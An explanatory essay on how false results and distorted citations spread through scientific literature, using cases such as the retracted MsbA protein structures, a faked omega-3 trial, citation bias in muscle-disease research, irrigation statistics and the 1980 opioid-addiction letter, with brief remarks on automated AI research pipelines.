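# How errors spread through chains of research results and citations

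## What it means for one result to rest on another

A chemist takes a published measurement as given and designs an experiment around it. Another group builds a computer model on the experiment, and a few years later a review article presents the model to readers who never looked at the measurement. This saves a great deal of work because nobody has to establish everything from the beginning. It also means that much later work can depend on a false result, sometimes long after someone has shown it to be false. Most of what is known about this problem comes from medicine, biology and psychology. That knowledge is now relevant to the newer question of whether AI systems that do research would accumulate early mistakes faster than people do.

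### Five papers and one program

In 2001 Geoffrey Chang, a crystallographer at the Scripps Research Institute in San Diego, published the structure of a protein called MsbA in *Science*. MsbA sits in the membrane of the bacterium *E. coli* and moves molecules across it. It is one of the ABC transporters, a large family of proteins, some of which help tumours and bacteria resist drugs. According to Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, nobody had imaged a whole transporter of this kind before, so there was no other structure to compare with Chang's.

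Crystallographers determine a protein's structure indirectly. They fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein, record the intensities of thousands of scattered beams, use these to compute a map of where the electrons are, and fit a model of the protein chain into the map. The intensities come in pairs, I+ and I−, which would be almost equal without certain heavy atoms in the crystal. The small difference within each pair helps determine the map, and its sign distinguishes the protein from its mirror image.

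Chang's group used a home-made program to convert each intensity into a related quantity, F. The program swapped the two members of every pair. *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) shows that this reversed the sign of the difference between them, Δ = |F(h,k,l)| − |F(−h,−k,−l)|, throughout the dataset. Here h, k and l label a beam.

A mistake like that doesn't wreck the map, as Jeffrey showed by making it on purpose with data from two other proteins. The standard software first locates the heavy atoms, and it always finds two candidate arrangements, each the mirror image of the other. Normally one of them yields a readable map and the other yields nonsense, and the crystallographer keeps the readable one. With the signs flipped, the wrong arrangement yielded the readable map. The usual quality statistics were almost the same as for correct data, but the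 map was a mirror image of the correct one. Whether anyone would notice depended on how sharp the map was. The direction in which the protein's helices twist would reveal the mistake at a resolution of 1.8 ångströms, but it is very hard to make out at 4.5 ångströms, the resolution of Chang's first structure.

The group built a normal protein into a mirrored map, and nearly every atom ended up in the wrong place. The fit was poor, as measured by the free R factor, which crystallographers compute on data held back from the fitting. Jeffrey thinks its high value should have been a warning, but the group attributed it to disorder in the crystal and fitted sixteen copies of the structure at once, which lowered it by seven percentage points. Four more papers followed between 2003 and 2005, two on MsbA from other bacteria and two on a different transporter, EmrE. Each used new data, but the group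 processed all of it with the same program, and in Jeffrey's judgement its earlier structures biased its reading of the later maps.

Some specialists never believed the first structure, because it clashed with biochemical evidence about how such proteins fold. "We looked at [the structure] and knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why," Christopher Higgins of Imperial College London told Gawrylewski. In *And the second shall be first* (2007), Petsko writes that a number of scientists could not publish results that contradicted the structures, and that he knew of at least one whose grant application failed for that reason. David Clarke of the University of Toronto had trouble getting journals to accept such results, according to a remark quoted in *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions* (2007), a blog post on the affair. He also sat on grant panels, where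 he saw applicants with conflicting data "given a rough time".

These recollections all date from after the retraction and come from critics of the structures or people sympathetic to them. They show that it happened to some groups, but not how often. Some contrary evidence did get into print, as described below.

The error came to light in September 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher, working in Switzerland, published in *Nature* a much sharper structure of a related transporter, Sav1866. Their structure fit the biochemical evidence but contradicted Chang's. Locher had kept working on it even though Chang had apparently beaten him by five years. Petsko's main lesson is that journals prize the first report of a finding, although in this case the second report exposed the error. Chang went back to his data and traced the problem to the program, which he said he had inherited from another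 laboratory. On 22 December, Chang, Roth and colleagues (2006) withdrew the three *Science* papers in *Retraction*. Retraction notices for the other two papers, in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, followed in 2007, and corrected structures came out late in 2007.

Commenting on the notice, a contributor to the crystallographers' mailing list who signed as Dima pointed out that the 2001 paper's methods section had named only standard software, so no reader could have known that the home-made program existed. Dima also asked whether, if Chang had got the program from another laboratory, that laboratory had used it too.

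### The parts of the case

A later result *depends* on an earlier one when researchers would have to change or drop the later one if the earlier one were false. The *descendants* of a result are all the results that depend on it, directly or through others. Gawrylewski gives 729 citations for the five papers, but that is a count of mentions, and many of the citing papers' results would hold without Chang's structures.

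P-glycoprotein is a human relative of MsbA that pumps drugs out of cells, including cancer cells. It had no detailed structure in those years, so several groups modelled it on MsbA. Becker, Depret and colleagues (2009), in *Molecular models of human P-glycoprotein in two different catalytic states*, report that most of the first models of the protein in its resting state rested wholly or remotely on the structures that Chang later retracted. Only two studies clearly stated that a model made purely from the MsbA pair could not fit the experimental evidence on which parts of P-glycoprotein lie close together. In one of them, the researchers still started from Chang's structure and moved the helices until the distances matched the evidence. Researchers fairly often make such adjustments when new data conflict with an accepted result, and this leaves the accepted result in place.

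The retraction notice did not fix any of this, and modellers had to start again from a different template. Ravna, Sylte and Sager (2007), in *Molecular model of the outward facing state of the human P-glycoprotein (ABCB1)*, used Locher's Sav1866 and cited four earlier models built on the withdrawn structures. Becker and colleagues used both Sav1866 and Chang's corrected MsbA in a paper published a little over two years after the notice appeared in *Science*. The false structure went unexposed for five years, the retraction notice came three months later, and the rebuilding continued well after that.

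A retraction also covers a whole paper, while an error may affect only part of it. The retracted EmrE papers had proposed that the protein works as a pair of molecules pointing in opposite directions, which several biochemical studies disputed. Korkhov and Tate (2009), in *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE*, argue that this claim was right, and the corrected structure supports it. Tate had a stake in the claim, since his own electron microscopy had also supported it. Anyone who rejected everything in the five papers would have discarded a result that was probably true.

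### Terms for publishing, checking and withdrawing

Before accepting a paper, a journal usually sends it to a few specialists for criticism, which is called *peer review*. Reviewers judge whether the methods are sound and whether the conclusions follow. They seldom rerun the analysis and, in the words of the blog post on Chang, "take a lot of things on faith". A *preprint* is a paper that its authors make public before peer review, or without it.

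Journals can mark a published paper as faulty in several ways. A *correction* fixes a mistake that does not change the main conclusions. An *expression of concern* warns readers of a serious doubt that the journal has not yet resolved. A *retraction* is the journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper, which normally stays available but is labeled as retracted.

The standard for retraction has changed over time. In 2010, *Science* published a paper describing a bacterium that could grow on arsenic in place of phosphorus. Two papers in the same journal failed to reproduce the finding in 2012, but the journal did not retract the original until 2025. Why Evolution Is True's *Science finally retracts the 2010 arsenic life paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon* (2025) quotes the editors as explaining that in 2012 the journal reserved retraction for cases where data had been manipulated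 or where authors had something to report about their own paper. The editors now also retract papers whose experiments do not support their key conclusions, even when there is no suggestion of fraud. For thirteen years, readers could find both the claim and its refutation in *Science*, with no retraction notice on the claim.

A *replication* is a new study that repeats an earlier one to see whether its finding holds. A *meta-analysis* combines the numbers from many studies of one question into a single estimate, so a false study can become part of the estimate without readers noticing. A *clinical guideline* is a set of recommendations to doctors that an expert body bases on such evidence, and an error in a paper can reach patients through it.

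*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on testing whether they do. An *automated research pipeline* is a system of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that proposes studies, runs them, writes them up and feeds the results into further studies. Such a pipeline is designed to build later studies on earlier ones, and these links may form much faster than they did between Chang's laboratory and the P-glycoprotein modellers.

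### Kinds of error, and how each comes to light

Chang's mistake was honest, but the same field has also had a case of fraud. M. Krishna Murthy, a researcher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, co-wrote a *Nature* paper on the structure of C3b, a protein of the immune system. The structure contradicted other published models, and the university investigated. In 2009 it found Murthy solely responsible for fraudulent data, as The Scientist reported in *Fraudulent paper pulled*. The journal took far longer to act, and Retraction Watch covered the delay in *Nature retracts paper six years after it was flagged for fraud* (2016). A co-author told Retraction Watch that the part his group had checked "looked alright to us".

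In both cases the first sign of trouble was a conflict with other evidence. Chang then looked for his own error and published it within about three months. Murthy did not agree to the retraction, and an institution with access to the records had to establish what had happened. Fabricated data can be perfectly consistent with the paper that reports them, so a careful reading may not reveal the fabrication.

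A person who reuses a study's data, code or materials may discover an honest mistake in them. In 2004 the biochemist Homme Hellinga's group reported in *Science* that it had redesigned a protein into a working enzyme. When John Richard, at the State University of New York at Buffalo, built his own experiments on the redesigned protein, he discovered that the activity came from contamination with the natural enzyme, according to The Scientist's *Rumblings over Science retractions*. Casadevall, Steen and Fang (2014), in *Sources of error in the retracted scientific literature*, examined 423 retractions in which no one had identified misconduct and found that laboratory and analytical errors were among the most common causes. The same team had earlier attributed most retractions to misconduct, but this doesn't show that most false results are fraudulent, because a journal that retracts papers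 mainly for misconduct, as *Science* once did, will leave many honest mistakes unretracted.

A false finding can arise by chance, without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a hundred teams each test a drug that does nothing, and each accepts a result that luck alone would produce one time in twenty. About five will report that the drug works, and an auditor could check their records and find nothing wrong. Checking the original work is therefore nearly useless for catching this kind of error. Replication matters so much here because only new data can show that the effect isn't there.

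With a misreported claim, the source is sound but a later account of it is wrong. For example, the blog post on Chang lists a *Nature* article among the papers he retracted, but he retracted no *Nature* article. The *Nature* paper in the story is the one by Dawson and Locher that exposed the error. Repeating an experiment would not help here, because someone has to compare the account with the cited work. A non-existent source is even easier to catch, because a search for the title will usually reveal it, if someone does the search.

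Faulty tools are the hardest of these to detect from the inside. Chang's case is an example as well as an honest mistake, since one program spoiled the data for two unrelated proteins. *Correlated errors* are errors that tend to occur together because the results share a cause, and they weaken the ordinary rule that several agreeing results are better than one. Shared software in machine learning carries the same risk. A borrowed starting model can have the same effect as a bad program. A paper on *ISOLDE*, software for building protein models, examines the first published structure of a complex called MCM, deposited in 2015, which contained many chemical bonds in unlikely shapes. Various researchers later published ten more structures of the complex. Each had between 87 and 140 such bonds, in largely the same places as the original. The later structures largely repeated the original's mistakes,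 so they don't independently confirm those details.

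## The difference between citing a result and depending on it

The later MCM structures inherited the first one's mistakes through the model, which a reader couldn't have seen from their reference lists alone. A citation shows only that one paper mentions another. A conclusion in a later paper depends on an earlier finding when the reasons given for the conclusion would no longer hold if the finding were wrong.

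Fu and Schneider, in *Towards Knowledge Maintenance in Scientific Digital Libraries with the Keystone Framework*, use nearly the same test. They call a statement in a paper a keystone if its unreliability would threaten the argument for one of that paper's main findings. A keystone citation is one that supports such a statement.

Papers often cite results that their own findings don't depend on. Scientists also cite work to introduce a topic, credit whoever got there first, compare results or criticise. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) reviews research which found that citations cluster in introductions and discussions. Much of the material in those sections could be removed without affecting the findings. Most citations are probably of this kind, but the share is hard to measure because someone who knows the field has to work through each paper's argument.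 Fu and Schneider needed a chemist with a doctorate to do this for a handful of papers.

A paper can also depend on work it doesn't cite. Chang's five papers depended on a home-made program that the first of them never mentioned. Researchers seldom cite what they regard as common knowledge, and someone who learned a false claim from a review will cite the review rather than the original paper.

### Some hard cases

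If a group borrows a method from a paper that turns out to be wrong, its own results may still be right, depending on which part it borrowed. Fu and Schneider studied a case of this in chemistry. Chemists can identify a compound by computing the magnetic resonance signals that each candidate structure would produce and picking the candidate that best matches the measured signals. A 2019 paper reported that one script in a widely used protocol for these computations gave different output on different operating systems because they sort files in different orders. A news headline warned of errors in more than 100 studies.

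The 2019 paper had named ten articles as affected, and Fu and Schneider concluded that six of them were not. Two had used only an earlier stage of the protocol, before the faulty script. One mentioned the protocol as a past success. Three cited it to justify fitting a straight line to the data, but the support for that came from another paper that the protocol cited. The remaining four had used the protocol to compute signals behind their main findings. Even these were at risk only if the researchers had run the supplied script on an affected system, and the articles didn't report whether they had. Ten articles are a small sample, but critics of the script had picked them out as affected, so one would expect a high share of them to be at risk.

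A false result can prompt a study without the study's findings depending on it. If a faked trial makes a treatment look promising and another group then tests the treatment on mice, the mouse data are as good as if the group had run the test for some other reason. Fu and Schneider leave the reasons for doing a study out of their definition. This seems right, because nobody has to withdraw the mouse findings, even though the false result wasted the group's time and perhaps steered a field in a poor direction.

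Dependence is harder to judge when an earlier result determines a trial's sample size. Researchers planning a trial often take the expected effect from an earlier paper and calculate how many participants they need to detect it. The number grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect half as large needs four times as many people. Suppose the earlier paper reports a difference of half a standard deviation between treated and untreated patients. If that is correct, a trial with about 64 people per group has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the true difference is only a quarter of a standard deviation, the chance is about 29%. The trial's measurements and the range of uncertainty around them are still sound. But if the researchers find nothing significant and conclude that the treatment doesn't work, that conclusion depends on the earlier paper, because it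 assumes the trial was likely to detect a real effect. One paper can therefore contain a result that depends on an earlier finding and another that doesn't.

When a claim has two supports and either would be enough by itself, the definition oddly implies that the claim depends on neither, because researchers could lose one and keep the claim. The claim does depend on the two together, since losing both would leave it unsupported. Fu and Schneider allow for this by recording whether a keystone statement cites one paper or several, because losing one source is a greater risk when it is the only one.

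A fabricated result may still be true, but it isn't evidence either way. It is sensible to treat it as missing and check which conclusions the remaining evidence still supports.

### A faked trial and the papers two steps away

In 2005 the journal *Chest* published a clinical trial by Wataru Matsuyama and colleagues. It reported that a diet rich in omega-3 fatty acids reduced inflammation and improved exercise capacity in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that makes breathing difficult. The journal retracted the paper in 2008, after the authors' university determined that Matsuyama had falsified data. For years afterwards no other trial tested such a diet in COPD patients for these effects, so researchers who wanted trial evidence for the claim had no other trial to cite.

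Hsiao and Schneider summarise a case study that followed citations of a retracted trial through 2019. The researchers could read 112 publications that cited the trial after its retraction, and only five of these mentioned the retraction. Of the other 107, 44 described the trial's methods or results, and 63 cited it for a general point or merely listed it. The citations that showed the least dependence on the trial were in four American patents, which included it in their reference lists but never mentioned it in the text.

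The researchers then took the 35 most recent of the 44 detailed accounts and found 161 publications that cited them. They could read 152 of these, and judged that 23 had probably picked up information from the faked trial without citing it. Eighteen of the 23 got it from the same review article, on omega-3 fats and inflammatory diseases of the airways. The review called the supplements particularly beneficial in COPD, but its only real evidence on inflammation in COPD patients was Matsuyama's trial. A reader who checked the reference lists of those 18 papers against a database of retractions would have found no problem.

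The 23 papers passed on the claim, but that doesn't make all their results invalid. One was a laboratory study of how lungs recover from dust exposure, which cited the supposed benefit in COPD to explain why the experiment was worth doing. Its findings don't depend on the trial. Another was a web page from an Irish supplement shop that recommended omega-3 fats to athletes, partly because COPD patients sometimes receive them. That advice depended partly on the trial. The case study also covers only one paper, in an area where nobody had published a competing trial, which makes it easier for a false claim to spread.

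Automated tools could at least narrow down what people need to read. *Addressing unreliability propagation in scientific digital libraries* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of finding papers whose main contribution becomes unreliable because they used an unreliable source. The team's first priority was to miss none of them, even if that meant flagging papers that turn out to be fine. But all its methods start from the papers that cite the source directly, so they would miss papers like the 18 unless someone repeated the search at each step in the citation chain.

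### The arithmetic of chains

*Finding Keystone Citations for Constructing Validity Chains among Research Papers* (Fu, Schneider and Blake, 2021) proposes linking papers through their keystone citations, so that one could trace dependence from paper to paper. Simple arithmetic shows how fragile long chains of this sort are.

Suppose a conclusion depends on n steps all being sound, and each step has probability p of being sound given that the earlier ones are. The probability that the whole chain is sound is then pⁿ. With p = 0.9 and ten steps, this is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the argument is more likely than not to contain a mistake even though each step looks quite safe. For a ten-step chain to have a 90% chance of being sound, each step needs about a 99% chance. Even at 99% per step, a chain of a hundred steps has only about a 37% chance of being sound.

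The 0.35 is the probability that the *argument* holds. The conclusion may still be true, by luck or for another reason, as with the claim about EmrE in Chang's retracted papers.

Independent lines of support, by contrast, make a conclusion more likely to hold. If three arguments each have a 0.7 chance of being sound, and any one of them would be enough to support the conclusion, the probability that all three fail is 0.3³, or about 0.03. The probability that at least one holds is therefore about 0.97. This calculation is valid only if the three fail independently, and a flaw common to all of them would undo most of the gain.

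In 1868 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued that philosophers should imitate the successful sciences. He wanted their reasoning to be less like a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link, and more like a cable, whose fibres can be slender if they are numerous and closely connected. A chain of reasoning can be much weaker than its weakest link. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. In 1981 the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt developed a similar idea, which he called *robustness*. A result is robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. Wimsatt also warned that methods that look independent often share an assumption nobody has noticed.

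Most research includes both results that depend on earlier ones and results that support each other independently. The steps within a single study usually form a chain, which is why one swap in Chang's program spoiled every step after it. The models of P-glycoprotein built on his structures made the chain longer. The biochemical evidence against his structures did not depend on X-rays, so when Dawson and Locher's structure agreed with it, the two together were much more convincing than either alone.

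Old findings are more likely to have several independent lines of support, because many groups have had reason to test them in their own ways. In a new and fast-moving topic, results more often rest on a single line of support, because people build on a result before anyone has reached it by a second route. If a chain has ten steps that are each 90% reliable, the whole chain is about 35% reliable. Giving each step a second, independent support that is also 90% reliable would make each step 99% reliable and the whole chain about 90% reliable.

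The formula pⁿ also leaves out the possibility that a later step will test an earlier one and catch its errors. John Richard found the contamination in Hellinga's redesigned protein because he tried to build on Hellinga's work. But building on a result doesn't always expose its errors. The modellers who used Chang's structure moved its helices around until they fit the data.

### When earlier statements sway later ones

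Several papers that report the same finding may not be independent evidence for it, although readers naturally count them that way. If five papers state that protein A activates protein B, the later researchers will usually have read the earlier papers, which may have affected how they interpreted their own data.

In *Microparadigms*, Rzhetsky, Iossifov and colleagues (2006) tried to measure this effect. They used software to extract 3.3 million statements about interactions between molecules from 78 journals, then arranged the statements about each pair of molecules by date. This gave 2.5 million chains of 1s ("A acts on B") and 0s ("A does not act on B"). Unlike in the calculation above, every link in a chain concerns the same claim, and none logically depends on the one before it. With 3.3 million statements in 2.5 million chains, at least two thirds of the chains must contain only one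 statement, so the evidence on influence comes from the rest.

Neighbouring statements agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. That alone proves little, because competent people investigating the same fact ought to agree. So the team built a model of how a chain grows. The model assumes that there is a true answer for each pair of molecules. A scientist who adds to the chain either repeats an earlier statement or runs an experiment. The experiment may give a false positive or a false negative, and a negative result may go unpublished. The scientist interprets the experiment in light of what others have published, giving their own result a weight of 1 and each published statement a weight that the team calls its *momentum*. If momentum is zero, scientists rely only on their own data. If it is large, and larger for the majority view than for the minority view, the first few papers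 can determine what all later scientists conclude, including those whose own data point the other way.

The estimated momentum was above zero but below 0.1, so scientists gave their own result at least ten times the weight of any single published one. Statements on the majority side carried considerably more weight than those on the minority side. Some influence is reasonable, since an experimenter who gets a surprising result should suspect the experiment. But Rzhetsky and colleagues calculated that the influence was stronger than it should be if the aim is for the last statement in a chain to be correct. Gully Burns of the University of Southern California, who had no part in the work, suggested to Ganguli in *Microparadigms in cell biology?* that one reason may be that journals want new data, which makes it hard to publish a paper that only reproduces someone else's.

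The team could not determine from the model how many of the statements were true, because two accounts fitted the data. Experiments go wrong either less than 5% of the time or more than 90% of the time, and the team gave the second account a probability of 0.73. That probability deserves little weight, because it would be strange for experiments to nearly always report the opposite of the truth. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout the model turns an error rate of 4% into 96% but leaves the published statements unchanged. Agreement among papers therefore can't settle which account is right, and somebody has to check a sample of the claims independently, as the team recommended.

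The estimate of momentum is indirect too, because the team inferred it from patterns in sentences that software extracted, without observing scientists reinterpret results. The team also ran a simpler check that is easier to trust. They read a random sample of 200 of the statements about fruit-fly molecules by hand and found that only 107 rested on original experiments.

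## How a claim gains authority by being repeated

Nearly half of the 200 statements about fruit flies that Rzhetsky's team read by hand were not based on original experiments. Repetition can also turn a guess into common knowledge if each writer states it a little more firmly than the last, even though everyone's data are sound.

### A protein in diseased muscle

Inclusion body myositis gradually destroys older people's muscles and disables them. Many specialists have held that the patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined how this belief had spread. He searched PubMed, a large index of medical research, for every English-language paper that addressed the claim. He found 242 papers, with 675 citations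 among them, and drew a network with papers as points and citations as arrows.

He then compared ten papers that reported experiments on the question. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers nevertheless received 94% of the citations to the ten papers.

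Greenberg calls this *citation bias*. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones, so hostility to rival groups doesn't explain the bias. The laboratory never cited one of those two papers again, although it cited other experimental papers on β amyloid 104 times. Greenberg also built a simulated network in which every supportive statement cited the contrary results available at the time. In that network, an algorithm like those search engines use to rank web pages placed five of the six neglected papers among the authorities.

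His second category is *amplification*, in which support for a claim grows through citations to papers that contain no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007 the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while critical citations reached only 21. Much of the growth came through review articles. Of all the possible citation paths from paper to paper, 95% pass through four reviews by a single research group. Someone who relied on those reviews would probably not have learned that the contrary experiments existed.

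Greenberg uses *invention* for claims that arise in the act of citing:

- A hypothesis can become a fact. One experimental paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the flat statement that the deposits come before other damage.
- A citation can lead nowhere. Of 37 citations supporting the idea that β amyloid builds up early, nine led to papers with no statement about the order of events.
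- An author can reverse the sense of a result. One group found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation of the claim.
- A conference abstract can pass for a full paper. Greenberg found 12 abstracts that authors had cited in this way, which gave the impression that the methods and data had been through peer review.

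He found the same problems in grant proposals. The US National Institutes of Health released nine funded proposals that mentioned the claim, and eight contained citation bias or invention. One justified its focus on β amyloid by stating as fact that the protein builds up early, but the two papers it cited had described this as a hypothesis or a likelihood.

Some of these classifications require judgement. A colleague checked Greenberg's extraction of text and citations for only 17% of the papers, though these included all the experimental ones. Greenberg accepts that "confirmed" might be a defensible description of a few affected fibres. But the contrast between 94% and 6% depends much less on how one reads particular sentences.

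All of this can happen without dishonesty. Greenberg suggests that the belief may be an *information cascade*, in which people follow the prevailing view instead of acting on their own knowledge. Many authors may never have seen the contrary results. Negative findings also spread poorly because the people who obtain them have little reason to keep writing about them.

Leng (2018), in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, found a similar pattern in research on diet and heart disease. By 1968 four randomised trials had tested whether people who already had heart disease benefited from changing the fat in their diet. The leader of the Oslo trial thought his results supported the diet, while the researchers in the other three thought theirs did not. Of 28 later reviews that favoured the diet, 23 cited only the Oslo trial. Across the whole literature, the three unfavourable trials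 together received slightly more citations than Oslo did, so a count of total citations would not have shown the bias in the favourable reviews.

### Counting paths through five papers

In Greenberg's network, 636 citations form 220,553 supportive *citation paths*. A path is any unbroken sequence of citations from one paper to another. An example with five imaginary papers that all state the same figure shows how so few citations can form so many paths.

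| Paper | Basis for the figure | Papers it cites | Paths that start there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original data | none | 0 |
| B | None given | none | 0 |
| C | Citation | B | 1 |
| D | Citation | B and C | 3 |
| E | Citation | A, C and D | 7 |

Three paths start at paper D: D→B, D→C and D→C→B. When E cites a paper, it gains one path to that paper, plus one for each path that starts there. Citing A therefore gives E one path, citing C gives it two and citing D gives it four.

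The network has six citations and eleven paths. Only one path, E→A, ends at data. Six end at B, which has none, and the other four stop partway, at C or D. Of the seven paths that reach A or B, six (86%) end without data.

Suppose a sixth paper cites C, D and E. It adds three citations and fourteen paths, bringing the total to 25 paths, though nobody has measured anything new. In Greenberg's network, supportive paths grew 777-fold while citations grew sevenfold. Most of that difference comes from how paths multiply, so it doesn't mean that conviction grew 777-fold. Path counts are more useful for finding where the support for a claim ends up.

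### Two numbers about irrigation

Writers on food and water often state that irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw from rivers, lakes and aquifers. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced both figures through about 3,700 documents, the oldest from 1966. They searched a full-text database of publications, checked whether each document contained the figure, and followed the citations given for it.

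The team sorted the documents by how each one supported the number. Some cited another source, some presented original data or calculations, and some stated the number with no support. A fourth group had been cited for the number but didn't contain it. The team put documents it couldn't obtain in a separate category.

Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the figures contained original data. But about 30% of the documents in each network were endpoints, where the trail of citations stopped, which could give the impression that hundreds of researchers had arrived at the figures independently.

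For the 40% figure, about 40% of citation paths ended in documents that didn't contain the number, and about another 40% ended in documents that stated it without data or a source. For the 70% figure, each share was about 30%. These shares add up to the headline result that 60–80% of paths end without supporting data. A further 11% ended in documents the team couldn't obtain.

The formula in the methods section, however, counts documents instead of paths. It divides the number of documents that lead to a given kind of endpoint by the total number of documents. In the five-paper example, C, D and E all lead to B, so the result would be 60%, whereas counting complete paths gave 86%. E also leads to A's data, so a document can have both good and bad support. A document that leads to both a bare assertion and a source without the number would count twice in the sum of the two shares. Such double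 counting must be limited, because both networks have fewer citations than documents. Still, the 60–80% is best read as the approximate share of documents with at least one route to an empty endpoint.

The earliest source with data that the team found for the 40% figure was a forecast from the 1970s, in which the Soviet hydrologist L'vovich estimated that irrigation would need to supply 40% of the world's *grain* by 2000. Only one document in the network cites him. The most cited authority for both numbers is Aquastat, a database run by the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations. Its data on irrigated grain cover only 47 countries, none in Europe or the Americas, and nobody has updated the values since 1995.

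Authors also changed the meaning of the numbers as they passed them on. In about 9% of paths, they restated a hedged figure such as "approximately 70%" as fact, and in about 8% they hedged a figure that had been stated as fact. Some confused water withdrawn with water consumed, although much of the water that farmers withdraw flows back into rivers and aquifers, where others can use it.

Puy and colleagues then worked out what the available data would support. For grain, they calculated the irrigated share as

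100 × (irrigated yield × irrigated area) / (irrigated yield × irrigated area + rainfed yield × rainfed area).

They repeated the calculation many times with values drawn from the range of published estimates. The area of rainfed farmland affects the result most, because estimates run from 700 million to 1,600 million hectares. If irrigated wheat yields 4.5 tons per hectare on 350 million hectares and rainfed wheat yields 3.5 tons per hectare, irrigation produces about 39% of the total with the smallest estimate of rainfed land and about 22% with the largest. Across all the runs, the share ranged from 18% to 50% and was below 40% in four runs out of five. These calculations cover wheat and maize, so they test the claim about "all crops" only indirectly.

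The share for water ranged from 45% to 90%, but 95% of the runs fell between 70% and 85%. The familiar 70% is therefore plausible and perhaps slightly low, even though the citations for it are poor. Puy and colleagues think that both ranges understate the uncertainty, because the models share assumptions that nobody has varied, such as a single map of irrigated land.

Most of the documents don't depend on either number, which usually appears in the opening lines to show that irrigation matters. Some uses are more consequential. According to Puy and colleagues, a widely used land-surface model takes the 70% figure as an input for calculating soil moisture, and the World Bank has used it to argue for moving water from farms to industry and households.

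### Five sentences on addiction

In January 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had reviewed the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients. The letter did not cover people who take opioids at home for months or years.

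*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 later publications that cited the 1980 letter. Eleven other letters that the same journal printed around that time had a median of 11 citations. Of the 608 publications, 72% cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 81% didn't mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. One author wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction", according to CBS News.

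Citations of the letter rose sharply after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in the mid-1990s. Leung and colleagues believe these citations contributed to the opioid crisis by calming doctors' fears about long-term use. Over 183,000 people in the United States died from prescription opioids between 1999 and 2015. But OxyContin's manufacturer was misleading doctors over the same period, and its marketing may have caused part of the rise in citations. In 2007 the company and three executives pleaded guilty to criminal charges over the deception. The letter probably contributed to the crisis, since it gave salespeople and lecturers a respectable reference, but nobody can tell from citation counts how many prescriptions it influenced.

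The concept of "pseudoaddiction" also spread in opioid prescribing with hardly any evidence behind it. The term, coined in 1989, means that patients who seem addicted may really be seeking relief from undertreated pain. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that had discussed the concept by 2014. Only 18 of these added to it or questioned it, drawing on anecdote or theory, and none tested it empirically.

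### What copied misprints reveal

Many of these authors presumably took their references from other papers, and sometimes there is hardly any other explanation. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (Treasure, 2014) describes a citation analysis of 51 studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Fourteen cited a 1944 lecture on chest surgery that has almost no bearing on the operation. The lecture's title gives no hint of a connection, so a literature search would not have turned it up. Only two studies cited a small comparative study that directly questioned whether the operation works.

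Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, used misprints to estimate how often citations are copied from other papers' reference lists. A 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which they used as their example, had about 4,300 citations by late 2002. Of these, 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page number or year, but only 45 of the misprints were different. One wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two people will rarely make the same slip independently in a long string of digits, so the repeats must mostly come from copying.

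Authors copied the 45 original misprints 196 − 45 = 151 times, or about 3.4 times each. If they copy correct references as often as faulty ones, every reference taken from the original paper also leads to about 3.4 copies. The share of references taken from the original is then 1 / (1 + 3.4), or about 23%. Correcting for errors made while copying lowers this to 22%. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, by the same two researchers, extended the analysis to twelve well-known physics papers and concluded that authors copy 70–90% of their references.

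Simkin and Roychowdhury first presented the result as an estimate that only about 20% of citers had read the paper. Critics objected that a physicist may read a paper carefully and still copy the reference from somebody else's list to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that anyone who had tried to find the paper with a wrong page number would probably have noticed the mistake, and that a person with the original at hand had little reason to copy. Both points are fair, but neither applies to someone who read the paper years earlier. Simkin and Roychowdhury later conceded that they could not strictly prove that copiers hadn't read the paper, but argued that not having read it was the simplest explanation.

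The researchers dealt better with some narrower doubts. Some authors repeat their own misprints, or a co-author's, and allowing for this raised the simple estimate from 23% to 29%. The citation database had also introduced some errors. When the researchers checked 88 apparent misprints against the citing papers, 16 of the references were essentially correct. Neither problem is big enough to overturn the finding that copying is common. But the method needs papers with hundreds or thousands of citations, and people often know the content of such famous papers from textbooks, so the share of citers who go to the source may be different for ordinary papers.

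In 2025 Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies that checked citations in medical papers against their sources, and found that about 17% of the citations did not properly support the statement attached to them. About half of those errors were serious. These errors were people misattributing claims, which is a different problem from the references to non-existent works that language models sometimes produce.

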